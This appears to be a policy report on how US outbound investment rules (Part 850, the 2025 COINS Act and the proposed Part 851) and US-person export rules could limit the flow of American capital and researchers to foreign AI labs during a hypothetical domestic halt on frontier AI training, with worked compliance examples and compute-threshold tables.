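# US outbound investment limits and US-person rules as tools for reaching foreign AI development during a domestic halt

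## What a halt inside the United States would leave open

US outbound investment rules limit where Americans may invest abroad, and US-person rules limit what work Americans may do for certain foreign programs. Federal officials wrote the outbound rules to keep some American capital away from Chinese firms in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. The US-person rules are older and began with weapons programs; since 2022 they have also covered help for advanced chipmaking in China. Both sets of rules would matter a good deal if the United States ever tried to slow AI development at home, though neither deals with that now.

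A domestic halt would be a binding US order that stops the training of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the best current capability, inside the country. No such order is in force as of December 2026, but limits on frontier AI are under discussion. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Four months earlier, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories worry that AI systems able to do AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or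 control the results. They also point out that every company and every country is under heavy pressure not to slow down alone. In a comment published with the statement, Shengjia Zhao wrote, "This works only if it is done internationally."

A domestic halt is the case in which it is not done internationally.

### Leakage and its channels

Leakage occurs when one country bans an activity and it continues in another. Climate economists use the word for factories that move abroad to escape a carbon price. For AI, the worry is that an investor who can no longer fund a training run in California could fund one in Beijing or Paris instead, and some of the people who would have run it could take jobs there.

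Money and people are two of the channels, and they tend to move together. The executive order behind the outbound program was partly a response to this. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the order described a threat from both American investment and the "intangible benefits" that often come with it and help companies succeed. A venture fund provides contacts and advice as well as money. A researcher brings working knowledge, much of it unwritten, of what a large training run needs and which approaches have failed.

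Chips and computing power fall under a separate and much larger body of law, the export controls on hardware. Foreign labs are short of computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in one year than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu did together. Chinese firms have made up part of the shortfall by smuggling chips and by renting American computing power in data centres outside China. A recent Commerce Department rule closes the rental route, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis of US technology controls from 2 December 2026. In Rhodium's model, American computing capacity in 2027 would be 12 times what Chinese firms can use, instead of 6 times, if the government firmly controlled rental and smuggling and withdrew export licences for Nvidia's H200 chip. A more transactional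 policy that lets Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies would shrink the ratio to between 5 and 3 by 2030. Rhodium did not model a halt, which would probably make the rental question more pressing because American data centre operators with no frontier models to train would be looking for other customers.

The last and hardest channel to close is published research and downloadable models. The export regulations exclude published information and the results of fundamental research. Once a developer has released a model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work), nobody can recall them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, described how a user can download such a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products with no trace of its origin. The committees were worried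 about Chinese models entering the United States, but American models can spread abroad in the same way. Any American model released before a halt would stay available to foreign developers as a starting point.

Outbound investment limits restrict the flow of money, and US-person rules restrict the flow of people and their help. From here on, this report focuses on those two channels and covers chips and open publication only where they change what money or people could achieve.

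### How far behind the foreign labs are

How much leakage matters depends on how good the foreign labs already are. Leakage could continue for years with little effect if they were a decade behind US labs, but if they were level, the most advanced development would be happening abroad from the day the order took effect.

The most recent estimates put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. That series ends in December 2025. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier.

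The four-month figure is newer, but it compares open-weight models (those that anyone can download) with closed ones, not China with the United States. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The difference in score is about the same as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The figure is still a usable proxy for the gap between the two countries because Chinese developers now dominate open-weight releases; the House committees concluded that the United States has no competitive alternative at the price and performance buyers want.

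Current estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones in cybersecurity, one of the abilities a government contemplating a halt would care about most, differ by only a month or two. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), scores where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in this area. Their main evidence is a September 2026 report by an American developer, which found that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months before. That finding suggests a lag of about five months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as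 models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) forecasts that the lag could grow to as much as nine months as export controls and a crackdown on copying take hold.

Outside China, US labs have fewer strong foreign competitors. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, the French company Mistral's Medium 3, released in May, scored about 135, compared with about 147 for OpenAI's o3, released in April, and 139 for DeepSeek's R1, released in January. The Mistral score is now old and has a wide margin of error, but it suggests that the best non-US lab has been Chinese. Epoch lists Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom because the lab has an American owner and its headquarters in London. An order that stopped training only in the United States would leave open what such a company does elsewhere.

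CAISI's eight-month figure is based only on publicly released models. American labs hold some models back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so the American lead at the start of a halt might be longer than eight months.

A more basic problem with using the gap to predict the effect of a halt is that it reflects conditions in which both countries are still training models. A seven-month lag does not mean that Chinese labs would draw level seven months after American training stopped, because the gap could change once one side stopped. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) make this argument in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic computing power, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The derived part includes smuggled chips, training environments bought from American suppliers,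 espionage, returning researchers, the use of American models as research tools, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They single out distillation because its effect is plausibly large and it looks fixable.

If much of foreign developers' progress is derived from US models, a halt would slow them too. Copying from a model that has stopped improving can bring a developer close to it, but gives much less help in getting past it. However, money and people leaving the United States would strengthen foreign labs just as those labs had less to copy. Nobody has a good estimate of the net effect, so the naive estimate of seven months could be too short or too long.

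The policy debate involves the same uncertainty. According to Rhodium Group's summary, Anthropic and many of those who favour strict technology controls believe the United States can accept a slower pace of development only if China slows down too. Jensen Huang, until recently the head of Nvidia, and others reply that tighter controls would speed up China's drive for self-reliance and waste the chance to keep it dependent on American computing. The debate is mostly about chips, but it also applies to capital and talent, because cutting off American help slows a foreign lab only to the extent that the lab cannot replace it.

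### How a state binds conduct abroad

A government that wants to limit leakage has to regulate activity in other countries. States have long claimed a few grounds for doing so, and the usual one is territory. Anyone inside the country is subject to its law, whatever their nationality, so a ban on signing a certain kind of deal applies to a foreign investor who signs it in New York.

Nationality is another ground for jurisdiction, so a state may regulate its own citizens wherever they live. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court relied on citizenship to uphold contempt fines against an American living in Paris who had ignored subpoenas to come home and testify. But American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise in the text.

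Countries also regulate the companies formed under their laws. A Delaware corporation is American even if all its business is in Asia, and its Shanghai branch is part of the same legal person. A subsidiary incorporated in Shanghai is a separate foreign company, but a government can reach it by putting the duty on its American parent. The outbound program does this for foreign companies and funds that Americans control.

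Through export controls on chips, the United States also claims authority over goods abroad, which is more contested. American-made items, and some foreign items made with American technology, stay under US rules as they move between other countries. These controls do little to restrict the movement of money or of what a person knows.

None of these grounds covers a French engineer in Paris who works for a French lab with French funding. The United States could reach such a person only through controls on goods or pressure on the French government. Enforcement abroad is also limited. Congress can make an act in Beijing illegal for an American, but US agents cannot make an arrest there, so enforcement depends largely on what the person owns in the United States and whether they want to return.

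### Who counts as a US person

Part 850, the outbound investment regulations now in force, defines a US person as any US citizen or lawful permanent resident, any entity organised under US law, including its foreign branches, and any person in the United States. The export regulations use nearly the same definition for the US-person rule, Section 744.6, but add people whom the United States has accepted as refugees or granted asylum. A refugee who leaves the country while keeping that status can therefore remain a US person under the Commerce Department's export rule but not under the Treasury's investment rules.

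A US citizen living in Beijing is a US person under both regimes for as long as she keeps her citizenship, even if she has not been to the United States in twenty years. A permanent resident who has moved to Paris is also a US person, but a green card holder who settles abroad for good can lose permanent resident status and the obligations that come with it.

A Chinese national working at a lab in California on a temporary visa is also a US person, but only because he is in the United States. Once he leaves, he stops being one under both rules, unless he has a green card or, for the Commerce Department's rule, refugee or asylum status. He could then work for a lab in Shanghai, or invest in it, without either rule applying to him as a US person, though controls on specific technology he takes with him may still apply. This is the most consequential of the four cases for a halt, because the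 rules may stop covering the people whose departure matters most.

The rules apply to US persons, but they do not make everything a US person does for a foreign lab illegal. The citizen in Beijing is barred from making certain investments in Chinese AI companies. A different agency's rules govern whether she may work for one.

### Two agencies and five dates

The Treasury's Office of Investment Security runs the outbound investment program, which bans some investments in sensitive technology in a country of concern and requires notice of others. Under Part 850, the only country of concern is China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods, software and technology, and administers the US-person rule. That rule, published in the eCFR as *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, bars unlicensed support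 for listed activities such as weapons programs and military intelligence. Training a frontier model is not on the list, but work on one could still count as support if the worker knows it may assist a listed activity.

The Treasury and BIS are meant to have separate responsibilities. The US-person rule does not apply where another federal department already requires a licence or imposes a ban. The division is less clear in practice because, according to Rhodium Group, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the recent BIS rule on rented computing.

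Most of this law is recent:

- **October 2022.** BIS extends the US-person rule to cover help for advanced chipmaking in China.
- **August 2023.** President Biden signs Executive Order 14105, which names China as a country of concern and tells the Treasury to regulate American investment there in three areas of technology.
- **January 2025.** Part 850 takes effect on the 2nd, and the outbound program begins.
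- **December 2025.** Congress enacts the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, on the 18th as part of the annual defence bill. The program now has a statute of its own.
- **October 2026.** The Treasury proposes new regulations, Part 851, to carry out the COINS Act and replace Part 850 for future deals. Comments are due by 7 December 2026, and Part 850 stays in force in the meantime.

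## How the Treasury's outbound investment rules work today

Under Part 850, American investors determine for themselves whether the rules ban a deal, allow it if they report it, or do not cover it. The Treasury does not screen investments one at a time, and it does not give investors a list of Chinese companies to avoid, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). When a commenter asked for a list, officials replied that it would change often, miss companies and tempt targets to restructure to stay off it, according to the notice that introduced the final rule, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024).

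Part 850 carries out Executive Order 14105, which rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most US sanctions. President Biden used the order to declare a national emergency over countries of concern that are advancing in technologies critical to military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber capabilities. A president can change the order's list of those countries. The order requires the Treasury to ban deals where the target's work poses a "particularly acute" threat to national security, and to require notice of deals where the work may contribute to the threat. In Part 850, the banned deals are "prohibited transactions" and those requiring notice are "notifiable transactions".

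The proposed Part 851 would replace the current AI tiers with a flat ban, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). For now, complying means answering questions about the investor, the target, the deal, the target's work, the exceptions, and what the investor knew.

### Why the Treasury regulates money at all

Because China is a rich country, a Chinese lab that loses 20 million dollars in American investment can probably replace it at home. The Treasury's case for a ban therefore depends on the benefits that come with the money. In the final rule, it lists standing and prominence, managerial help, access to markets and to networks of investors and talent, and easier access to further financing. It argues that these intangible benefits often make American investment worth more than the capital alone.

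A well-known venture capital fund that backs a young lab often takes a board seat, helps with hiring and makes the next round easier to raise, because other investors treat the fund's choice as a sign of quality. A lab that is already famous and has experienced managers gains less from such backing. In a domestic halt, the help with hiring would probably matter most, because American investors would know which researchers had just lost their projects.

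This rationale explains why Part 850 focuses on deals that give the investor some involvement, mostly leaves out passive holdings, and covers only China. The Treasury says it is worried about a government that directs companies to obtain sensitive technology and compels them to share it with the military and security services. A halt would presumably be motivated by the dangers of frontier AI itself, which a lab in a friendly country could also create.

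### Who is investing

Part 850 binds US persons directly and, through the US parent, reaches the foreign companies they control. The *Outbound Investment Security Rule (U.S. Treasury)* (2024), the text of Part 850, defines a controlled foreign entity as a foreign entity in which a US person holds more than 50 percent of the votes or of the board's voting power. A foreign fund also qualifies if its general partner or investment adviser is a US person, regardless of how much of its money is American.

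Control passes down a chain of companies. If an American company owns 60 percent of a Dutch firm that owns 55 percent of a Singaporean one, the Singaporean firm is a controlled foreign entity, even though the American company's economic share of it is 33 percent. If the American company owned 45 percent of the Dutch firm instead, Part 850 would count only its proportional share of the Singaporean firm, about 25 percent, and the Singaporean firm would fall outside the definition.

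An American parent must take "all reasonable steps" to stop an entity it controls from making a deal that the rules would ban the parent from making. It must also notify the Treasury of any deal by the entity that the parent would have to report if it made the deal itself. If the entity makes a banned deal, officials look at whether the parent used its shareholder rights, signed compliance agreements with the entity, trained staff and audited its controls.

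Part 850 also covers Americans with senior jobs at foreign firms that no American controls. It bans them from knowingly directing a prohibited transaction, which means using their authority as an officer, director or executive to order, decide on or approve it. In the Treasury's example, an American on a foreign company's investment committee violates the rule by voting to buy shares in a developer of quantum computers, knowing that the purchase would be banned for a US person. An American accountant who checks the target's books on management's instructions does not violate the rule, because he has no authority over the decision.

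An American executive at a foreign firm can avoid liability by recusing herself from a deal. She must take no part in approving or recommending it, handling its documents, or negotiating with the target. The firm can then go ahead without her. The ban therefore deprives the foreign investor of one American's judgment on one deal, and the Chinese target may lose nothing.

The ban on directing also does not apply to notifiable deals, and it does not stop Americans from working for a foreign investor or for the Chinese company that receives the money.

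### Whether the target is a covered foreign person

Most covered foreign persons are what Part 850 calls a "person of a country of concern" engaged in a listed activity. Four kinds of tie to China are enough:

- An individual is a Chinese citizen or permanent resident, and is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident of the United States.
- A company has its headquarters, its principal place of business or its legal home in China.
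- The target is part of the Chinese government, acts for it, or is under its control.
- People or entities with any of these ties together hold at least 50 percent of a company's votes, equity or board voting power. The test then repeats for any company in which that company holds at least 50 percent.

A company can meet the ownership test wherever it is located. In one U.S. Department of the Treasury example, a company outside China qualifies because six of its ten directors are Chinese citizens. A start-up in California can qualify if its founder is a Chinese citizen without a green card and keeps a controlling stake. Commenters asked for relief for such founders and for people who hold both Chinese and third-country citizenship. The Treasury refused both requests. It reasoned that dual citizens might still be subject to Chinese laws that compel them to disclose information.

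Companies that leave China are harder to classify. The Chinese start-up Manus AI moved its legal home to Singapore, and the Treasury struggled to justify reviewing an investment in it by the American fund Benchmark Capital, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*.

A company that does no AI work itself can also be a covered foreign person if it holds a stake, a board seat or management rights in Chinese companies that do such work, and those companies account for more than 50 percent of its revenue, net income, capital spending or operating expenses. The investor adds up the companies' percentages, leaving out any company that accounts for less than $50,000 a year, but cannot combine percentages from different measures. A holding company that earns 30 percent of its net income from one Chinese lab and 21 percent from another is covered, because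 the total is 51 percent. It would not be covered if it earned 21 percent of its net income from one lab and put 30 percent of its capital spending into the other.

An American can therefore buy a stake in a Japanese conglomerate with a small Chinese AI subsidiary, unless she has reason to know, for instance from the prospectus, that the conglomerate will pass her money to the subsidiary.

### Which deals count

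Part 850 covers six types of deal with a covered foreign person, whether the investor makes them directly or through an intermediary:

- buying equity, or an interest that can become equity, such as convertible debt;
- lending on terms that give the lender a share of profits, a right to appoint directors, or similar powers that an ordinary lender lacks;
- converting an interest acquired since 2 January 2025 into equity;
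- acquiring, leasing or developing land, facilities or other assets in China that the investor knows or plans will lead to a listed activity there;
- forming a joint venture anywhere in the world with a person of a country of concern, if the investor knows that the venture will engage or plans to engage in a listed activity;
- buying a limited partner's stake (a passive investor's share) in a foreign fund that the investor knows will probably back Chinese companies in semiconductors, quantum technology or AI, if the fund then makes a covered deal.

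The rules do not cover ordinary loans or underwriting a share offering without acquiring any of the shares. They also do not cover a bank's transfer of money for someone else's investment, even if the bank knows what the money is for. Contracts for technology licensing, consulting and procurement are not covered either, unless the parties use them to evade the rules.

The gap for consulting fits poorly with the Treasury's own rationale for the rules. An American adviser paid by the hour can give a Chinese lab managerial help and introductions without investing in it, and Part 850 would not apply. Other laws might, depending on what the adviser does and for whom.

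### What the target trains

Whether an AI deal is banned or reportable depends on what the target intends its system to do and how much computing power went into training it. Meeting any one criterion in the first two rows below is enough.

| Result for a covered deal | Use of the AI system | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Its design is exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or the target intends such a use | More than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data are primarily biological sequences |
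| Notifiable | Its design is for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, but not exclusively; or the target intends it for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots | More than 10^23 operations |
| Neither | None of these uses | 10^23 operations or fewer |

A notifiable deal is prohibited if the target is on certain government blacklists. These include the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations, and the Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies. US investors can therefore be barred from funding a start-up with a small model that is on the Entity List, but allowed to fund a larger unlisted rival.

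Each step in the exponent multiplies the amount of computing by ten. The notice threshold of 10^23 is low by current standards. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) counted two models above it in 2017, five by 2020 and 127 by 2024. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about three times the threshold amount.

The main ban threshold, 10^25 operations, is a hundred times higher. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model to pass it, in March 2023, and developers had announced more than 30 such models by June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Not all of them are impressive today, and Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* treated the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Google's Gemini Ultra as the weaker models above the threshold. xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations by Epoch AI's estimate, or 50 times the threshold.

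Some serious Chinese labs do a lot with little computing and may fall short of the ban's threshold, which is set at the scale of the original GPT-4. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model that CAISI placed about eight months behind the frontier, is a borderline case. DeepSeek reports that the model has 49 billion parameters active at a time and trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so the main stage of training took about 9.4 × 10^24 operations, some 6 percent below the threshold.

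The Treasury's counting rules might close that gap. An investor has to add up the computing behind every model that went into the final system, including any model from which another was distilled. DeepSeek trained several specialist models after the main stage and then distilled them into one, so their training counts toward the total. Read literally, the rule also adds the computing behind an American model to that of any Chinese model distilled from it. Many modest Chinese models might then exceed 10^25 operations, though an outside investor would often have no way to know about the distillation.

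When the Treasury consulted on the thresholds, several commenters wanted the ban to start at 10^26, which would have matched the Biden administration's separate order on AI. The Treasury chose 10^25 after looking at which existing models each option would catch, including models from China. It set the notice threshold similarly, by checking how many publicly known Chinese models would fall above it. Another commenter proposed a test based on the computing clusters needed for frontier training, but the Treasury put that off as needing more study. Such a test would be useful in a halt because it would identify a lab preparing for a large run before the run took place.

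The Treasury also expected the numbers to go out of date, and Part 850 requires it to reassess them periodically. Two years later it proposed dropping them. Rhodium Group explains that the technology is advancing too fast for one benchmark to identify advanced models.

A company that substantively modifies someone else's model also counts as its developer, and the Treasury gives removing safeguards as an example. Fine-tuning an outside model for internal, non-commercial use does not by itself trigger the rules, unless the use is sensitive, such as surveillance or robot control.

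### Exceptions and exemptions

A deal that meets all the tests so far can still be lawful. Part 850 takes the following out of both the ban and the notice requirement:

- Investors may buy publicly traded securities on any exchange or over the counter in any country, as well as shares in US-registered funds such as index funds. Derivatives are also exempt if they carry no right to the target's equity or assets.
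- A limited partner may invest in a pooled fund if it commits no more than $2 million, or if it has a binding contractual promise that the fund will not use its money for a covered deal.
- An American buyer may acquire every interest that persons of a country of concern hold in a company, provided that the company is no longer a covered foreign person afterwards.
- An investor may pay money that it had already bound itself, before 2 January 2025, to supply to a fund on request. A contract to buy into a particular company does not qualify if the deal closed on or after that date.
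- An employee may accept shares or options in a covered foreign person as pay, and may exercise the options.
- An American parent may fund a controlled foreign entity's work outside the listed activities, or maintain listed work that the entity was already doing before 2 January 2025.
- A bank in a lending syndicate may end up with voting rights after a borrower defaults, if it is not the syndicate's agent and cannot act against the borrower on its own.

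The first two exceptions do not apply if the investor obtains rights beyond standard minority protections. A fund can buy a Chinese developer's shares on the Hong Kong exchange, but it cannot negotiate special rights over how the company is run. This fits the Treasury's theory that an investor's involvement matters more than its money. Investors who buy listed shares can still support the price at which a lab raises its next round, and passive investors can supply capital directly by buying newly issued shares.

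The employee exception could matter in a halt because AI labs compete for researchers partly with equity. Under Part 850, an American who joined a lab in Shanghai could take a large part of her pay in its shares.

Two further exceptions depend on the Treasury Secretary. The Secretary can designate a third country that addresses similar outbound investment risks, and can then except types of deal involving that country's people and companies if its government is likely to address the security concern. The Secretary can also exempt a single deal as being in the national interest, after consulting other departments. The Treasury expects to do so only in exceptional circumstances. The considerations include supply chains, defence needs and American technological leadership. During a halt, an investor might well cite technological leadership as a reason to own part of a foreign lab that was still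 training.

### What the investor knew

Most of the duties under Part 850 depend on what the investor knows at the time of the deal. Knowledge includes actual knowledge, awareness that a fact is highly probable, and reason to know, which means that a reasonable and diligent inquiry would have revealed the fact. Without the reason-to-know standard, investors could comply most easily by asking no questions.

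Officials judge an investor's inquiry on all the circumstances, including what she asked, what promises she sought in the contract, whether she checked public and commercial databases, and how she reacted to warning signs such as evasive answers. A written assurance from the target helps but does not guarantee protection. If she made a proper inquiry but the target deceived her, she has not violated the rules, even if the target was doing banned work.

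This rule is sensible for a diligent investor but rather weak as a way to stop money, because usually only the lab knows precisely how much compute it used for training. Commenters on the draft rule also warned that privacy concerns and legal restrictions in China could keep investors from collecting information there. The Treasury acknowledged the difficulty but still expected a diligent inquiry to be enough to identify a covered target.

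The rules leave another opening because an investor has no duty to monitor the target after closing. If the lab later moves into listed work, her original investment stays lawful unless she knew, or should have known, that the change was highly probable. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace a lab at 10^24 operations today would cross 10^25 in roughly 17 months. An investor would find it hard to claim she didn't expect this if the lab's business plan promised a much larger model. Buying more shares in a later round would be a new deal, and she would have to apply the tests again.

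If she later gains actual knowledge of a fact that would have brought the deal under the rules had she known it at the time, she must notify the Treasury within 30 days. Reporting does not settle whether she should have known earlier, and a violation can lead to civil or criminal penalties.

The 30-day limit also applies to ordinary notifiable deals, and it runs from the day the deal is completed. The investor describes the target, the price, her stake, any board seats, the commercial reason for the deal and the known users of the target's products, and she must keep the supporting documents for ten years. She may receive only an automatic acknowledgement. In about 21 months, the U.S. Department of the Treasury received roughly 100 notifications for AI and semiconductors combined. The notices help officials see where American money goes and decide whether to change the rules, but they do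 not let the Treasury stop a deal before it happens.

### One fund and three labs

Suppose a venture fund organised in Delaware wants to pay 20 million dollars for new shares and a board seat in one of three private AI labs. The first, in Shanghai, is training a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 operations. The second, also in Shanghai, uses 10^24 operations, intends no military, surveillance or other listed use, and is not on any blacklist. The third is in Paris, has French owners and directors, holds no interests in China, and uses as much computing as the first.

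| Question | Shanghai lab, 3 × 10^25 | Shanghai lab, 10^24 | Paris lab, 3 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the investor a US person? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the target a covered foreign person? | Yes: Chinese company, listed activity | Yes: Chinese company, listed activity | No: no qualifying tie to China |
| Is this a covered type of deal? | Yes: purchase of equity | Yes: purchase of equity | No, because the target is not covered |
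| What does the training compute imply? | Ban: above 10^25 | Notice: between 10^23 and 10^25 | Nothing under Part 850 |
| Does an exception apply? | No: private shares with a board seat | No: private shares with a board seat | None needed |
| Does the fund know the relevant facts? | Yes: the lab disclosed them | Yes: the lab disclosed them | Yes, but they trigger no duty |
| Result | The fund may not invest | The fund may invest and must notify within 30 days | The fund may invest and need not notify |

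The fund cannot make the first deal legal by sending the money through a company in the Cayman Islands, because the rules cover indirect purchases, however many intermediaries the fund uses. The fund could buy shares in the same lab if the lab were listed on a stock exchange and the fund gave up the board seat and any other special rights.

The second result changes more easily with the facts. If the lab's pitch to investors describes a run of 2 × 10^25 operations that the 20 million dollars will help pay for, the fund has reason to expect banned work and should treat the deal as prohibited. If the lab's training compute were below 10^23, with the same harmless uses, the fund would not have to report the investment.

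If Chinese citizens without American citizenship or green cards held half of the Paris lab's equity, the lab would count as a person of a country of concern, and the ban would apply as it does to the first lab. Because the lab's owners are French, the fund can take the board seat, help the lab hire researchers and introduce it to other American investors without telling the Treasury.

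## What the 2025 statute and the October 2026 proposal change

Until December 2025, the outbound program depended on a national emergency that the president has to renew every year, and any president could have ended it by revoking Executive Order 14105. The COINS Act put the program in statute as a new title of the Defense Production Act of 1950. Some members of Congress had sought limits on American investment in China since 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*, and by 2025 the idea had bipartisan support. The day before the Act became law, Republican senator John Cornyn introduced a nearly identical bill, the U.S. Senate's *Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025* (2025). His cosponsors included Democrats Elizabeth Warren and Catherine Cortez Masto.

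Most of the Act's definitions follow Part 850. The law firm Covington (2025) found that nearly all of the late changes to the definitions seemed intended to match the Treasury's final rule, and that Congress left any remaining inconsistencies for the Treasury to resolve.

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 8521* (2025) requires the Treasury Secretary to issue rules on reporting within 450 days, by 13 March 2027. The Secretary "may" also prohibit deals in the most sensitive technologies, with no deadline for doing so. If the Treasury thought bans were too costly, it could satisfy the Act by collecting notices alone.

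### What the Act fixes and what it leaves to the Treasury

Congress wrote the list of countries into the Act. The definitions, at *50 U.S.C. § 4589*, name China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela "under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros". The executive order let the president change the list, but the Act gives the Treasury Secretary no power to add a country.

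The Treasury's proposal covers only five of the six countries. The law firm Wiley's alert, *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), lists China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Venezuela is probably left out because of the wording about Maduro, whom US forces captured in January 2026. None of the four added countries has a frontier lab, so for AI the program would still mostly concern China. Russia's inclusion could matter more if other restrictions loosen. The Associated Press article *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) reports that the proposal came days after President Trump waived sanctions on Russia following a diesel deal.

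The Act covers five sectors:

- semiconductors and microelectronics
- AI systems
- quantum information technologies
- high-performance computing and supercomputing
- hypersonic systems, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound

The Treasury decides which activities in each sector are serious enough for a ban, so it could keep, change or drop a compute threshold for AI. It can also add technologies or new types of deal after consulting congressional committees and taking public comment. Any addition must concern the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern.

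The Act also makes it easier for a company to count as Chinese. Under Part 850, private Chinese shareholders bring a company based elsewhere into the program only if they hold at least half of its equity, its shareholder votes or its board's voting power. The Act adds companies "subject to the direction or control" of a country of concern, of a company based there, or of a member of that country's political leadership.

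The Treasury proposes to go further and extend the rules to companies that any Chinese citizen or permanent resident can direct. According to Rhodium Group, the person would only need the power to direct the company's management, "whether through the ownership of voting securities, by contract, or otherwise." Suppose a Chinese founder in Singapore, with no US citizenship or green card, holds 20 percent of a lab's shares. Part 850 would probably not cover the lab on that basis alone, but the proposed rule would if a shareholders' agreement let him direct its managers.

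The Act keeps the main exceptions for listed securities, passive fund stakes and routine banking. It also lets the Treasury exempt small deals, "ordinary or administrative" business transactions, and shares in foreign funds whose regulator has standards comparable to those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Part 850 exempts shares that an employee receives as pay, but the Act does not specifically mention them. Whether an American researcher may accept equity from a Shanghai lab will therefore depend on the Treasury's final wording.

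The Act exempts contracts that are secondary to a covered deal, such as an agreement to supply raw materials, but not contracts for "technology transfer or technical knowledge transfer". An American company that forms a joint venture with a Chinese lab and promises to train the lab's engineers could not use this exemption for the training. But a consulting contract with no investment attached is not on the Act's list of covered deals, and the Treasury would have to add it.

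Investors would get more help in applying the rules. Congress required a process through which they can ask the Treasury whether a planned deal would be banned. The answer would not bind the government, and officials could give it in confidence or publish it as anonymized guidance. The Act also permits a public database of covered companies, which the Treasury rejected in 2024. The database would not be exhaustive, so a lab's absence from it would not mean that investing in the lab is allowed. If the Treasury builds the database, companies may be able to petition for removal, and members of the public could submit evidence about a company in confidence.

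A separate part of the Act, in the U.S. Congress' *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries* (2025), gives the president a power closer to sanctions. He may bar Americans from buying significant amounts of a Chinese company's equity or debt if the company knowingly has significant operations in defence or surveillance technology. The outbound program mostly does not restrict listed shares or ordinary bonds, but this part has no exception for either. It would be of limited use against a lab that trains general-purpose models for businesses and has no significant defence or surveillance work.

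Congress authorised 150 million dollars a year for the first two years, but it still has to appropriate the money. The Act expires on 18 December 2032, seven years after enactment. It leaves the president's emergency powers intact, so the government could rebuild the program by executive order if Congress let the statute lapse.

### A ban on investing in any Chinese AI developer

The Treasury published its proposal for Part 851 on 22 October 2026. These are the main changes for an investor interested in AI:

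| Question | Part 850, now in force | Part 851, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| May an American invest in a private Chinese AI developer? | It depends on the system's use, its training compute and whether the developer is on a blacklist | No, unless an exception applies |
| Where is a company's principal place of business? | Mainly where its management directs the business | Also where its main business activities take place |
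| Does the Pentagon's 1260H list matter? | No | Yes: it turns a notifiable deal into a prohibited one |
| What must an American executive at a foreign investor do? | Stay out of directing prohibited deals | Also notify the Treasury of notifiable deals she knowingly directs |

The proposal uses the term "super intelligence system", or "SI system", for what Part 850 calls an AI system. The Treasury's term covers software and machines already on sale, whereas AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Rhodium Group paraphrases the definition as including anything that runs on a model, such as agent software, humanoid and industrial robots, autonomous vehicles and drones. The ban would therefore cover a Chinese start-up that makes warehouse robots as well as a lab training a frontier model.

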